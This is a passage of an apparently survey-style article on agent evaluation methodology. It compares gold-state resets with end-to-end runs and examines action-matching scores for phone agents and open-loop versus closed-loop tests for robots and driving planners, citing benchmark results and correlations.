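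On GAIA2, agents saved scripts and reused them. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and later tasks that reused it had the same limit. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. Some of that difference may come from easier tasks or more careful models. The script is also hard to place in the two-by-two design, because the faulty limit is in a file but the agent's reason for trusting the file may be in its history.

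End-to-end runs did worse with a larger context window. At the standard limit of 200,000 tokens, the software summarises older history when the window is nearly full. With a limit of a million tokens, nearly all of the history stayed in the prompt. Success on SWE-Bench Pro then fell below the isolated scores by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro, so lost detail in the summaries can't be the main cause. Sinha and colleagues separated self-conditioning from the effect of length, but this experiment can't, because its isolated runs start with an empty history and it has no equally long history without errors for comparison. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the causes.

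Training can remove much of the loss. A smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, scored 20.2 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro in long sessions than in isolation. Froger and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on assistant tasks that involved no software engineering. The loss was 21.9 points after training on isolated tasks, but 6.0 after training on series of six tasks that continued an old session of about 100,000 tokens. Training on single tasks placed after such a session reduced the loss to 6.3, so most of the benefit came from practice with long histories. Only about a quarter of the tasks in those old sessions had gone well, so the model also practised working after failures.

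### Clearing the environment but keeping the history

In *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents analyse data in a notebook that keeps its variables and results between requests, with an average of 33 requests per task. Later requests often build on earlier results or return to an earlier version of the analysis. Accuracy was nearly 47 points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first, though later requests also tend to be harder. In the most common type of error, the agent handled the current request correctly but used a wrong result from an earlier one.

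Xu and colleagues cleared GPT-5.4's notebook once during each task but left the conversation in place, so the agent had to rebuild what it needed from its own record. The reset left the environment blank, whereas a gold reset would have supplied the correct variables. They compared accuracy on the remaining requests with accuracy on the same requests in an uninterrupted run. Clearing the notebook helped slightly on tasks where the uninterrupted run had gone badly or moderately well, and hurt substantially where it had gone well. They interpret this as a trade-off, since the reset removes faulty results in some runs and useful ones in others.

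That is plausible, but the way they grouped the tasks would produce some of this pattern even if clearing the notebook had no effect. They sorted tasks by the accuracy of the uninterrupted run and then measured the change from that same accuracy. A run that did badly partly by chance will tend to do better on a second attempt, and a run that got everything right can't improve. Sorting the tasks by a separate uninterrupted run would avoid this. The harm to good runs is the stronger finding because it was large. It suggests that GPT-5.4 often couldn't rebuild its work from the conversation alone.

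### Correcting only one of the two

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing all four conditions. Its first experiment uses AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each slot. The researchers collected 319 moments when an agent had just entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there with different versions of the history. The wrong value stayed in the grid each time.

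With the original history, the models got 50% of the next two or three unfinished slots right. When Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, accuracy fell to 44%. When they left the error in and added a truthful note with the correct value, accuracy rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of equal length. The rewritten history and the truthful note both contain the correct value, so its presence can't explain the difference. A model may not return to a slot that its history shows as finished. But most of the harm from the rewritten history fell on other slots, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that.

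Their second experiment uses AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps with a shared database. They paused runs on 65 tasks just after the agent's first successful change to the data. They then chose separately whether the database contained the change and whether the history contained a success message or a failure message. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed the task at these rates:

| | History shows success | History shows failure |
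|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 49% | 38% |
| The change is missing | 28% | 45% |

The top left is a full gold-state reset, and the bottom right is an end-to-end run in which the action failed and the agent knows it. Their success rates differ by only about 3.5 points. Starting from the end-to-end run, correcting only the history lowers success from 45% to 28%, and correcting only the environment lowers it to 38%.

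Splitting the gap with the formula above therefore gives contradictory answers. Going through the top right, the agent's history causes a 10-point loss and the damaged environment appears to give a 7-point gain. Going through the bottom left, the damaged environment causes a 20-point loss and the agent's history appears to give a 17-point gain. Most of the harm here comes from a mismatch between environment and history, so it can't be divided into fixed shares for each. If the history wrongly shows success, the agent may leave out a change that the task needs. If it wrongly shows failure, the agent may make the change twice, which in an accounts office could mean paying a supplier twice. On tasks where the change added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added a second copy in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

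The size of this effect probably depends on the task and on the wording of the messages. The failure message stated that no data had changed, which was more explicit than the success messages. When the experiment was extended from two models to eight, the interaction was clearly positive for six of them. In a similar experiment on AgentCE-Bench, the interaction was only about 4 points and was clear for just one model.

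### What each comparison isolates

| Experiment | Environment | History | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | None | Correct or with planted errors | Cost of errors in the history, apart from length |
| Wang and colleagues | The same throughout | With added failures or neutral text | The same cost for an agent in an environment |
| Li, Gao and colleagues | Fixed passage and questions | Gold or own answers | Cost of own answers, including questions that no longer fit |
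| Froger and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | Restored for each task | Blank or own | Net effect of a long history from other tasks |
| Froger and colleagues, GAIA2 | Fresh or own | Blank or own | Net effect of both together |
| Xu and colleagues | Own or blank | Own | Value of the work saved in the environment |
| SWE-Residual | Original or flawed | Blank | Cost of a flawed environment |
| Pakhomov and colleagues, AgentCE-Bench | Contains an error | Original or corrected | Effect of correcting only the history |
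| Pakhomov and colleagues, AppWorld | With or without one change | Success or failure message | All four conditions for a single action |

The agent's own environment with a gold history is the condition with the least evidence. Only Pakhomov and colleagues tested it, and they altered one action or message per run, mostly in runs that a different model had started. None of these experiments paired an environment that the agent had damaged over many steps with a complete, correct history. Such a history would describe work that is missing from the environment, so the test would partly measure how well the agent notices the contradiction.

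There is more evidence on pairing a gold environment with the agent's own history, but little of it concerns steps that depend on each other. The issues in SWE-Bench Pro are separate tasks, and the running-total task has no environment. A benchmark like ChainSWE could fill this gap by restoring the correct codebase before each bug and keeping the transcript of the agent's earlier work, as long as it told the agent about the change. Otherwise, the agent's history would describe patches that are no longer in the code, and the result would mix the effects of its past errors with those of a mismatch the evaluator created.

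## When do gold-state tests make an agent look worse than it is?

Most coding agents in the studies above scored higher when they started from the evaluator's code than when they started from their own. But agents that operate phones, websites and desktops can do better on a live device than on recorded tasks. This is largely because evaluators score recorded tasks by comparing each of the agent's actions with the one a human demonstrator took on the same screen.

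Action matching of this kind underestimates agents in two main ways. Suppose the accounts office's agent is looking for the supplier's email, and the demonstrator tapped the search box. If the agent scrolls down to the email instead, it fails the step, although scrolling would have worked. If it taps the wrong email, it also fails, although on a live phone it could see its mistake and go back. If the evaluator requires a match at every step, the agent fails the whole task in either case.

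The demonstrations also contain errors. Yang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the reference actions in AndroidControl, a widely used collection of recorded phone tasks, have the wrong action type or screen position. An agent that always acted correctly would match only about 80% of the steps. If the errors were spread at random, it would match every step in only about a third of five-step tasks.

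Scoring rules also vary between studies. Some accept any click within a fixed distance of the target, which is generous for small buttons and strict for large ones. UI-TARS-1.5-7B matched 45.2% of steps in Yang and colleagues' corrected sample of AndroidControl, and 69.1% in Qu and colleagues' evaluation, which left out the steps that open an app.

### Live success above the offline score

In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested agents both ways on everyday tasks in Chinese phone apps. Annotators recorded 109 tasks totaling 545 steps. In the replay, a task counted as successful only if every action matched the recording. In the live test, the agents ran on real phones and could take any route. GPT-4o then judged from the record of each run whether the agent had completed the task.

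| Agent | Steps matched in the replay | Tasks matched at every step | Tasks completed live |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

All three did better live, by 4 to 10 points. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to recovery, since an agent on a live phone can return to an earlier screen and try again. Recovery wouldn't have to be common to have this effect. If about a quarter of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's mismatched actions did no lasting harm, its effective success rate per step would rise from 77.4% to 82.8%. Over five steps, the average task length, that gives 0.828⁵, or about 39%, which is its live result. The harmless mismatches could just as well be valid alternative actions, which this comparison doesn't separate from recovery.

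The size of the gap is uncertain for other reasons. The two UItron models went through reinforcement learning between the replay and the live test, so only UI-TARS-1.5-7B was the same model in both. Zeng and colleagues also dropped 23 of the 109 tasks from the live test because of problems such as automatic logins. In the extreme case where the agents failed all 23 in the replay, their replay scores on the remaining 86 would be about 37%, 51% and 60%, and most of the live advantage would disappear or reverse. Rescoring the replay on the same 86 tasks would show how much the dropped tasks affected the gap. GPT-4o may also have marked some failed runs as successes.

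In 2024, Boyuan Zheng and colleagues found that their web agent SeeAct completed far more tasks on live websites than its score on recorded pages suggested. They attributed much of the difference to tasks that could be completed in more than one way.

### A higher match score can hide a worse agent

Action matching may rank agents incorrectly because it can lower some agents' scores more than others. Yang and colleagues construct a small example to show this. At one screen, an agent can take the demonstrator's action, take another that works equally well, or make a mistake that fails the task.

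| | Demonstrator's action | Valid alternative | Wrong action | Match score | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second agent | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The second agent matches twice as often but makes five times as many mistakes. On tasks that require five such decisions in a row, the first agent would finish 59% and the second 3%. An evaluator who required a match at every step would pass the first agent on 0.03% of these tasks and the second on 1%.

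For a single agent on recorded screens, the match score can't exceed the share of valid actions, provided that the reference actions are right. But a higher match score doesn't guarantee that one agent is better than another. A new version of an agent may score higher because it makes fewer mistakes, or only because it copies the demonstrator's habits more closely. In the example, the new version scores higher even though it has become much worse. Likewise, a lower score may mean that the agent makes more mistakes, or only that it copies those habits less closely.

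Yang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on live success in a task of H steps:

success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − m − v)

Here m is the match score and v is the chance that the agent chooses a valid alternative on a recorded screen. As in the imitation-learning bounds, C measures how much more often the agent visits any state than the recordings do. Suppose an agent matches 80% of actions and chooses a valid alternative another 10% of the time. In the most favourable case, where C is 1, it completes at least half of its five-step tasks. But an evaluator who has only the match score must allow for v being zero, in which case the formula doesn't guarantee that the agent completes any tasks. The formula also applies only while the agent stays in states that the recordings contain, and a valid alternative may take it out of them.

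A real model showed a milder version of this problem. Yang and colleagues trained a small agent with and without written reasoning before each action. On recorded web tasks, it matched slightly more actions without reasoning (43.4%) than with it (42.7%). But without reasoning it completed only 12.2% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a set of live phone tasks, compared with 25.2% with reasoning. Removing reasoning also lowered its match score on recorded phone tasks, from 55.8% to 48.7%, but that drop was too small to suggest that live success had halved.

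Qu and colleagues also found that several models got higher match scores with reasoning switched off. With eight attempts at each step instead of one, the models scored higher with reasoning on, apparently because it leads them to try a wider range of actions. A test that allows one attempt and accepts only one action penalises that variety.

Match scores are more useful for comparing agents that behave alike. Yang and colleagues saved versions of two models at intervals during reinforcement learning and compared their scores on AndroidControl with their success on AndroidWorld. The correlation was 0.76 overall, 0.89 for training runs with a penalty that kept the model's choices close to those it made before reinforcement learning, and 0.63 for runs without it. The penalty probably keeps v and C fairly stable, so changes in the match score mostly reflect changes in the error rate. Without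 the penalty, the reward for matching kept rising during training while performance got worse on both the recorded and the live tasks.

### Accepting several routes

Evaluators can penalize valid alternatives less by recording more than one way to do a task. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 249 phone tasks collected from older adults in China. It uses recordings for 119 of them, in apps for payments, messaging, ride-hailing, shopping and travel, where a live run might involve private data or give different results from day to day.

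Annotators recorded several ways of completing each of these tasks. Software then matched screens that represent the same state, using features such as layout and key text, and merged the recordings into a graph. Each point in the graph is a state, and each link is an action an annotator took. An agent succeeds if it follows these links to the final state and then declares the task finished. Clicks may be up to 50 pixels off, and typed text may differ slightly.

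The graph accepts more routes than the annotators recorded. If two recordings share a screen, an agent can follow one up to that screen and the other after it. It can also take a wrong turn and come back if an annotator did the same. But every action has to match a link, so one action that no annotator took fails the task. Merging screens can also make an agent look better than it is. If two payment pages look alike but are for different baskets, a graph that treats them as one state may accept a route that doesn't work.

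Live scores in ElderBench are much higher than graph scores. Gemini-3-Flash completed 70% of the live tasks and 28% of the recorded ones, while Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 76% and 16%. The ranking of agents also changes. Among the four specialised phone agents, GUI-Owl-1.5 did best live and UI-Venus-1.5 did best on the graphs. However, the live tasks differ from the recorded ones and mostly involve different kinds of app, and Zhan and colleagues warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison. It is therefore still unknown how closely graph scores track live results.

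### Keeping the agent's own history

Another weakness of ordinary replays is that the agent reads a history of somebody else's actions. Semi-online tests still take every screen from the recording, but they keep the agent's own actions and reasoning in the history as long as those actions match the recorded ones. Two versions of this test handle a mismatch differently.

*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Semi-Online Performance (SOP), a test built from AndroidControl in which the first mismatch ends the run. One score is the average share of each task the agent completed before that point, and the other is the share of tasks it finished without a mismatch. After a mismatch, SOEval, from Qu and colleagues, marks the step as wrong, replaces the agent's action in the history with the reference action, and continues.

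Suppose an agent matches every action in a five-step task except the third. SOP gives it 40% for progress and counts the task as failed. SOEval gives it credit for four of the five steps. By the last step, the history in SOEval contains three of the agent's own steps and one of the demonstrator's. If the third action was a valid alternative, both methods still count it as an error, but SOP also gives no credit for the steps after it.

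Lu and colleagues report that SOP tracks success on AndroidWorld much better than ordinary matching does. In a linear fit, SOP scores account for 93% of the variation in live success (R² = 0.934), compared with 47% for ordinary AndroidControl scores. For example, AgentCPM-GUI-8B and UI-S1-7B matched similar shares of actions in the ordinary replay (69.2% and 68.2%), but UI-S1-7B completed about twice as many live tasks (34.0%, compared with 16.4%). Their SOP progress scores showed a similar gap, with 32.4% for UI-S1-7B and 17.1% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B.

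The advantage may be smaller than those R² values suggest. The results tables in *UI-S1* give all three scores for nine systems, which yield an R² of about 0.71 for SOP and 0.50 for ordinary matching. Five of the nine are versions of the same base model. A high R² also doesn't show how often agents succeed. UI-S1-7B finished 16.3% of SOP tasks without a mismatch, less than half its live success rate on AndroidWorld, though the tasks differ.

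SOEval makes less difference to the scores. Qu and colleagues tested eight models on five sets of recorded tasks. Averaged over the five sets, all eight models scored higher with SOEval than in an ordinary replay, by between 0.05 and 3.7 points. Only the history had changed, so a history of actions that weren't their own seems to have lowered the models' scores slightly. Sinha and colleagues found that a model's own history did harm when it contained errors, but SOEval keeps only the steps that the model got right.

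The averages are small, but the changes at individual steps are larger. Qu and colleagues sampled three models' answers 512 times at each of 3,438 steps. GUI-Owl-7B's chance of a correct action rose by an average of 45 percentage points at steps where its own history helped and fell by 39 points where it hurt.

Qu and colleagues also compared six models' scores with their success on AndroidWorld. SOEval scores correlated more strongly with success than ordinary matching scores did. Six models is a small sample, especially since each fitted curve has three parameters. Qu and colleagues describe SOEval as an approximation, not a substitute for live tests.

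### Is the fault in the matching or in the gold states?

Graphs and semi-online tests, like the replays they improve on, have no screen to show an agent that taps something no annotator tapped. More recordings make this happen less often, and a semi-online history changes what the agent reads, but neither shows how the agent behaves in states that the demonstrations never reached. An agent that would notice it had opened the wrong email and go back gets the same result as one that would reply to it. Measuring recovery requires an environment that responds to the agent's mistakes.

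Such an environment also removes the main faults of action matching, even if the evaluator keeps using gold states. Suppose the office restores a live mailbox before the download step and checks only whether the right invoice ends up in the folder. The agent can then search, scroll, or open the wrong email and close it again without losing credit. The single-round test in EvoCode-Bench works this way, and 12 of its 13 agents scored higher with gold states than on their own work. The low scores of phone and web agents in replays are therefore weak evidence that gold states themselves make agents look bad.

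Gold-state tests can still underestimate an agent even with a live environment and an outcome check. The agent may find the evaluator's files or history harder to work with than its own, which may explain the one exception among those 13 agents. A check for a fixed milestone can also fail an agent whose route doesn't pass through it.

The agent also gets no credit for mistakes it would have caught after the step ended. If it records €1,000 at the extraction step but would have checked that figure against the invoice before booking it, the reset evaluation counts the extraction as a failure and then replaces the figure before the agent can find the error. Longer steps leave more time for such corrections, and if the whole task is a single step, the test is an end-to-end run.

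## What do robots and self-driving cars show?

Researchers in robotics and self-driving have relied heavily on open-loop evaluation because real runs are slow for robots and dangerous for cars, while recordings of human experts are very easy to reuse. Real runs are also hard to reset. An evaluator can restore a mailbox in seconds, but somebody has to put the objects back by hand after each attempt by a robot arm, and nobody can restore a street with the same traffic in the same places. Researchers in both fields have therefore long asked how well open-loop evaluation predicts closed-loop results.

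Most open-loop scores measure how close a model's action is to the expert's, for example by the distance in metres between two paths, and not whether the action would have worked. Comparing such a score with closed-loop success therefore mixes the effect of the recorded states with the effect of the metric, as with action matching on phones. A few studies of robots and cars help to separate the two effects.

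### Recordings and a real robot arm

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to make a cheap robot arm pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. He set aside 25 of 225 human demonstrations and trained models on between 12 and 200 of the others. For each of 82 trained models, he measured the action error, which is the average difference between the joint positions the model commanded and those the demonstrator commanded in the 25 demonstrations. He then compared the errors with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm.

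A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. A value of −1 would mean that models with lower error always succeeded more often, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was negative for each kind of policy, ranging from −0.23 to −0.88. But the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, action error did not usefully predict which would do better.

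Across different kinds of policy, those with lower error tended to succeed less often, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success. A version of Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. This comparison covers only five groups of models, and a random ordering of five would give a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, one time in 12. The errors are also hard to compare because Cowling measured each policy over the number of steps it executes before planning again, which was 24 for Diffusion Policy and 100 for a policy called ACT, and predictions get worse further into the future.

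In 96% of that Diffusion Policy version's attempts, the arm never left its rest position. The same happened in 47% of attempts by SmolVLA, another of the policies, and in none by ACT or π0.5. Demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. But they include a short pause before the first movement, when holding still is correct, so a model that never starts gets credit for those frames.

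SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both plan 50 steps at a time. With 200 demonstrations, their action errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. When only attempts in which the arm moved are counted, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% and π0.5 in 73%. In those attempts, SmolVLA's action error had a strong negative correlation with success (−0.81).

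When an arm never leaves its starting position, compounding errors aren't the cause. The evaluator prepared that position, so a gold-state test on the live arm would catch the failure in a few seconds. Scoring how closely the model's output matches a recording hides it. Cowling suggests showing each model the opening frames and checking whether its output would move the arm, but he hasn't tested this yet. When he cut the opening pause from Diffusion Policy's training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. The measured error got slightly worse, but it was measured on a different set of frames.

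Some of the failures happened because the room was darker during the attempts than during the recordings. In brighter light, the same Diffusion Policy models started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2 of 50. The study also covers only one task on one arm, with about ten attempts for most models.

### Scoring the moments that matter

In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) keep the recorded states but change what they score. A gripper moving a bottle has to line up precisely to grasp it, but can then carry it high or low. Carrying takes up most of the recording and produces large, harmless differences from the demonstrator's path. These differences dominate an ordinary average such as the mean squared error (MSE).

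Huang and colleagues use an AI model to mark the short stretches of each demonstration that involve contact, precision or high risk. They compute the error only in those stretches and ignore small differences in timing. They also apply the same smoothing to the tested model's actions that the robot would use in a real run.

Across 27 policies in simulation, the new measure had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary error. The difference was greatest among five models trained on between 20% and 100% of the data. In this group, ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90 with success, so models with lower error tended to succeed less often. The model with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 9 percentage points below the best model's. The new measure had a correlation of −0.70 in this group, and the best model also scored best on it.

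With five models, the exact correlation means little, and the reversal isn't a general rule. In Cowling's experiments, more data reduced the error and raised success for every kind of policy. His largest training set was 17 times the size of his smallest, while Huang and colleagues' largest was five times the size of theirs. This wider range may have outweighed the harmless differences in movement.

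Critical intervals would probably have missed Cowling's motionless arms too, since nothing critical happens in the rest position. The measure was also less reliable for skills absent from the training data, where its correlation with success weakened to −0.69 and that of ordinary error to −0.36. Huang and colleagues recommend it for quick comparisons during development and don't claim it can replace robot runs.

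### Driving without a camera

For several years, researchers tested driving models mainly on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. A model receives the sensor data up to some moment and plans the car's path for the next three seconds, but it never drives the car. The evaluator measures how far the planned path is from the human driver's path and checks whether it overlaps with other road users.

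Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small network with no camera or other view of the road. It received only the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Its planned paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading model that uses cameras. Its collision rate was 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD, a difference of two or three cases in 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their model an impractical toy that couldn't drive a real car.

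Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the test without the recent path and added a check for plans that cross the edge of the road:

| Model | Distance from the human's path | Plans that collide | Plans that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, with cameras | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with cameras | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
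| The car's own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The blind model does so well partly because 73.9% of the nuScenes data consists of driving straight ahead. It also benefits from a version of the copying problem that Spencer and colleagues described. The car's recorded deceleration already reflects the human's decision to brake, so the model only has to continue it. The command also revealed part of the answer, because Zhai and colleagues followed common practice and derived it from where the human went in the next three seconds.

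Models with cameras relied on the same shortcut. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect objects, but its plans hardly changed.

### Simulating the consequences

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that open-loop and closed-loop scores were negatively correlated on nuPlan, a larger data set. Their learned planner scored 86 out of 100 in open loop but 54 in closed-loop simulation with traffic that reacted to it. Their rule-based planner scored 42 in open loop and 92 in the same simulation. In one scene, a simple rule-based planner chose a different lane from the human and stayed safely on the road, while the learned planner followed the human's lane until its small errors added up and it left the road.

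Dauner and colleagues then combined the two planners, using the learned one to adjust only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controller ignores. The car drove exactly as before, so its closed-loop score stayed at 92, but the open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84.

*NAVSIM* (2024) still starts from recorded moments but stops scoring distance from the human's path. The model plans four seconds of driving, and software simulates the car following that plan among traffic that moves as it did in the recording. The score is

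no-collision × on-road × (5 × progress + 5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort) / 12

where each term lies between 0 and 1. A plan that hits another vehicle or leaves the road scores zero, and a safe plan that differs from the human's can score full marks. The benchmark also leaves out scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction. On the remaining scenes, a model with only the car's motion and the navigation command scored 65.6%, models with sensors about 84%, and the human driver 94.8%.

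For all five types of planner tested, the NAVSIM score correlated more closely with closed-loop results than nuPlan's distance-based score did. Both scores are computed from recorded states, so much of the earlier disagreement must have come from the metric, not the resets.

### Eight methods and a correlation of 0.90

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for methods tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. In Bench2Drive, a model drives 220 short routes in a simulator with traffic that reacts to it. The model's driving score is the share of each route it completes, reduced by a penalty for each collision or traffic offence.

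| Method | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation is 0.90, and 25 of the 28 pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found no significant relation between distance from the human's path and the driving score among seven methods.

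Eight methods are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest methods, which are in the same order at the bottom of both lists. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.60, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence is therefore weakest for comparing strong methods, which is the choice a developer usually faces. Repeated runs of one model on Bench2Drive can also differ by about 5 points, nearly as much as the gap between the top two methods.

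SafeDrive ranks third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to cautious driving, which Bench2Drive penalises when it makes the car too slow. However, the version of the driving score used in this comparison doesn't deduct points for slowness, which is reported separately. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two methods that overtook it on Bench2Drive. The cause of the reversal is therefore unclear.

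### States near the human's path

A recorded moment can't show whether a model corrects its own mistakes. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) address this in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, the basis of NAVSIM's second version. They generate realistic camera views from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The model plans from each view, and the views nearest to where its first plan would have taken the car count most towards its score. The evaluator can prepare all the views in advance and test the model on them in parallel.

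Across 83 planners, this score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for a score based on the recorded moments alone. The improvement is modest, and the closed-loop runs lasted only eight seconds.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested driving models on ordinary right-angle turns. On NAVSIM's recorded turns, four models produced successful plans in 86% to 95% of cases. The researchers then had the models drive 269 turns in three realistic closed-loop simulators:

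| Model | NAVSIM score (second version) | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |

The model called garage has the lowest NAVSIM score but passed the most turns on two of the simulators. Its lead on Odyssey is within the margin of error, and its developers had already tested it on AlpaSim. The closed-loop rankings also differ between simulators. WA-JEPA was the best of the four on HUGSIM and the worst on AlpaSim, so a single simulator isn't a dependable measure of how well a model turns.

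Part of the gap between NAVSIM and closed-loop turns comes from how much driving each test covers. A NAVSIM test lasts four seconds, and in about half of the turn samples the car is already turning, so the model only has to continue the turn. If a whole turn required three such plans, a model that succeeds on 86% to 95% of plans would complete 64% to 86% of turns. Most of the closed-loop results are well below that range, even though Gao and colleagues used a more lenient pass rule for them that ignored red lights.

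They also compared garage's plans on AlpaSim from recorded states with its plans from states it reached itself. When garage started from the human's positions inside a junction, its plans strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames. When garage drove itself, its plans strayed outside the corridor in 12% of frames. The model and metric were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the states.

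Gao and colleagues tested the effect of a small error by rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered turns that a model normally passes. When they rotated it in the harmful direction, which differed between models, garage failed 3 of 17 turns, WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44, and the researchers' own model failed 5 of 27. Rotating it the other way caused no failures. These figures estimate how much an error at one step reduces final success, which gold-state tests don't measure. Here the reduction is about 0.2 to 0.3. Correcting the heading in the plans rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, compared with 3 of 71 when the correction had a random direction.

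Training results also suggest that the source of an error matters. The researchers' own model improved on all three simulators when its training included states it had reached by itself. They then trained it further on states in which they had pushed the car off course. It handled 23 of 27 such pushes without incident, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without those states, but it passed no more turns when driving by itself. An evaluator who plants errors and measures recovery could therefore overestimate how well an agent recovers from its own errors.

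### Household tasks

Simulated household tasks avoid much of the trouble with closeness scores because software can check whether, say, a potato is on the counter. *ALFRED* (2019), an early benchmark for agents that follow written instructions in simulated homes, includes a gold-state test. For the task "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", the evaluator can make the agent repeat the expert's actions until it has picked up a knife. The agent then takes over and has to find the potato. Both the environment and the history come from the expert, but the test scores whether the agent achieves the subgoal, not how closely its actions match the expert's.

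ALFRED tasks have 7.5 subgoals on average, and the first baseline model satisfied only about 8% of the goal conditions on full tasks. Researchers still use the subgoal test. *DAIL* (2025), for example, moves the agent along the expert's path before testing its navigation.

In *CALVIN* (2021), by contrast, a simulated robot arm receives a series of instructions, such as opening a drawer and then putting a block in it, and starts each one with the table as it left it after the last. *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes the usual test, which has 1,000 chains of five instructions and is scored by the average number completed per chain. If a chain ends at its first failure, an arm that completes each instruction 90% of the time scores 3.7 out of 5.

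Newer benchmarks develop both designs. *Behavior-Skill* (2026) divides 10,000 demonstrations of 50 household tasks into 235,492 short skill instances and evaluates each skill independently. Failures are concentrated in skills that involve a lot of contact with objects. *DexArena* (2026) includes ten long tasks for robot hands with no reset between stages. But its software changes the instruction or the policy as soon as a stage succeeds, so the robot doesn't have to recognise that it has finished the stage.

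*LADDER* (2026) gives the robot a single instruction for the whole task and varies the length from one to ten subgoals. Its 138 tasks include shorter and longer versions in the same scene, and object sizes stay the same so that grasping doesn't get harder. This is close to Zhao's proposal for testing whether an agent's failure rate rises within a task.

Better performance on single skills can carry over to whole tasks, though the evidence is limited. In *ManiUnit* (2026), a household robot policy completed 4% of full runs by itself and 18% when a planner could also use separately trained skills. The test used two activities with ten starting situations each, and it doesn't separate the effect of the skills from that of the planner.

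### What carries over to software agents

Closeness scores have the same weakness as action matching on phones and websites, and the remedy for both is to check what the action leads to. Recorded histories can also reveal answers in an office task. If the history shows that the demonstrator has just clicked the search box, an agent can guess that the next action is to type the supplier's name, even if it wouldn't have thought to search. Recordings of completed jobs also leave out agents that never begin, or that stop halfway and wait for a confirmation nobody will give.

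The numbers apply much less well to software agents. A car's heading can be off by any amount, and small errors can add up, whereas a click that is three pixels off usually has the same effect as a perfect one. But a wrong total in a ledger is harder to notice than a drifting car, because it looks just like a right one. Most of the policies in these studies also learned by imitation and have to act within a fraction of a second, while a software agent can often stop to run a test or reread a file.

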